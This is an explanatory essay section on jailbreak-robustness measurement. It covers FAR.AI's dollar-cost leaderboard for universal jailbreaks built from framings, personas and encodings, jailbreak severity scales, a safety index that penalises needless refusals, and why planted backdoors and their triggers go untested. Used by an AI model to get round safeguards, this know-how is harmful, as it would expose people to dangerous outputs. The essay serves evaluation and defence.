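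### Money

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. For its July 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), researchers tested hosted models from four companies through their ordinary APIs. They assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as story framings, personas and encodings. The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

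The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area.

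This criterion is easier to meet than Anthropic's. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of working on each request. It would almost certainly meet FAR.AI's 75% bar, but its chance of working on all eight of Anthropic's questions in a single pass is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

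The headline cost is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to extract harmful information in every area tested. The technical report supports only the weaker claim that $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. No jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

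An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. Candidates that survive face 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a success rate of 75% and one of 85%. In outline, the calculation is

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

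Suppose a query costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates pass the first check. The average candidate then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, which cost about 88 cents. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the search costs about $88 before the correction.

The correction raises the estimated effort of finding a jailbreak when the working ones are similar. This is hard to justify for an attacker who draws candidates at random, because they need the same number of draws on average whether the working jailbreaks are alike or different. Similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to block many similar jailbreaks with a single fix.

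The estimates depend heavily on the attacker's method. The last two columns of the table give the range across the four areas other than biology.

| Model | Spending per jailbreak found | Attacker who checks eight requests first | Attacker who runs the full test every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
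| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Gemini therefore "broke for under $300" only by the first measure. The models rank in the same order by every measure, and changes to the other assumptions did not alter that order. Timm and colleagues say the figures assume access to their tools and are more useful for comparing models than as absolute prices.

### What it means that a model held

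Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak in any area. If 1,000 random draws contain no success, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. A model that held can also still give some harmful answers, because a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests doesn't count as universal.

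The test is stricter than it looks because the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labelers judged successful. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would get a measured rate of about 69% and not count as universal. In biology the graders missed a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would usually fall short. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, since the same test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, finding none in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

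The lower bound of $14,200 is also hard to interpret. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and area without a universal jailbreak, although the price per query differs between models, and it is the same whether or not the attacker uses the cheap first check. By the published formula, skipping that check should make the search about 13 times as expensive on a model where almost no candidate passes it. The bound therefore looks more like a common ceiling than a separate estimate for each model, and it can't be used to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

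The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and revise the prompt. The researchers left them out because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where trying more fixed jailbreaks tends to stop helping. The dollar figure therefore covers only the cost of trying ready-made combinations, and an attacker who keeps revising prompts might succeed for less money.

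The leaderboard gives no false positive rate either, because all its requests are harmful. A system that refused everything would get a perfect result.

### Severity and needless refusals

Hours, attempts and dollars measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much damage it could do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a severity scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws.

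Anthropic had published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The draft shows in more detail how such a rating can work. It uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different tasks the technique works on.
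- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at level 0, whatever the other scores are.

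One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be at level 0 today because every scanner detects it. Since the rating depends on which other tools are available as well as on what the model does, reviewers would have to update old ratings from time to time.

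A severity scale is mainly useful for deciding what to do about a known failure, and doesn't measure how often a screen fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A common scale could at least help the two sides agree on which reports are urgent.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, accounts for needless refusals by combining the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Both sets of requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything on a sensitive topic. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the first version covers only harms that nearly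 everyone condemns and leaves out those where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

The index draws on five evaluations. One uses common jailbreak techniques, and another builds on *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety. By that benchmark too, a good safeguard must preserve usefulness.

The weight given to each rate can determine which model scores higher. Suppose Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If the refusal rate makes up two thirds of a weighted average, A scores 89 and B scores 92. If it makes up nine tenths, A scores 96 and B scores 91. An operator choosing between the two should look at the separate rates.

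The index does not test input screens for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Artificial Analysis runs these models locally without safety classifiers, but tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. The index may therefore compare a bare model with a model plus several filters. Testing open-weight models without filters is realistic for misuse, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. It is less informative for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own screen. Such a company would need to test the model and screen together.

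### Does anyone test for backdoors?

None of these programmes appears to test for planted backdoors. Anthropic's challenges and FAR.AI's leaderboard cover only jailbreaks. Gray Swan lists nine risk areas, and none is specifically about backdoors, although "security" is broad enough to include them. Artificial Analysis doesn't list backdoors among the risks for its index either. Anthropic's draft on cyber jailbreaks mentions backdoors, but there the word means malicious software, not behaviour hidden in a model.

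A practical reason for this is that a jailbreaker wants to get the model to do something recognisable, such as answer a forbidden question, and can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone looking for a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. FAR.AI's graders check for harmful answers, so they would miss a backdoor that flipped the label on a film review.

There can also be too many possible triggers to try. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester can try every single-token trigger, but there are 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at one cent per query would cost $10 trillion. A smarter search could help, but an outsider who sees only the model's text output has no gradients or internal activations to guide it. Even a smarter search would have practically no chance of finding the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

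Ordinary testing provides little reassurance about backdoors. FAR.AI can bound the share of jailbreaks that work because it samples at random from a pool it has defined. But a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger, and may well choose one that random sampling would never produce. Even millions of safe answers would show only that the trigger was not among the prompts. A tester who hit the trigger by accident and got a harmful answer would probably record it as a jailbreak.

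Testing whether a screen would catch a trigger is easier than finding an unknown backdoor, but it requires a model with a known backdoor unless the screen reads only text. Outsiders can't plant a backdoor in a company's hosted model. The developer could plant a harmless one in a private copy, such as the switch from English to German that Souly and colleagues used, and run the copy behind the production screens. This would give a detection rate for the backdoor and a false positive rate on clean prompts. For a text-only screen, the developer could add the trigger to harmless prompts and see whether the screen reacts.
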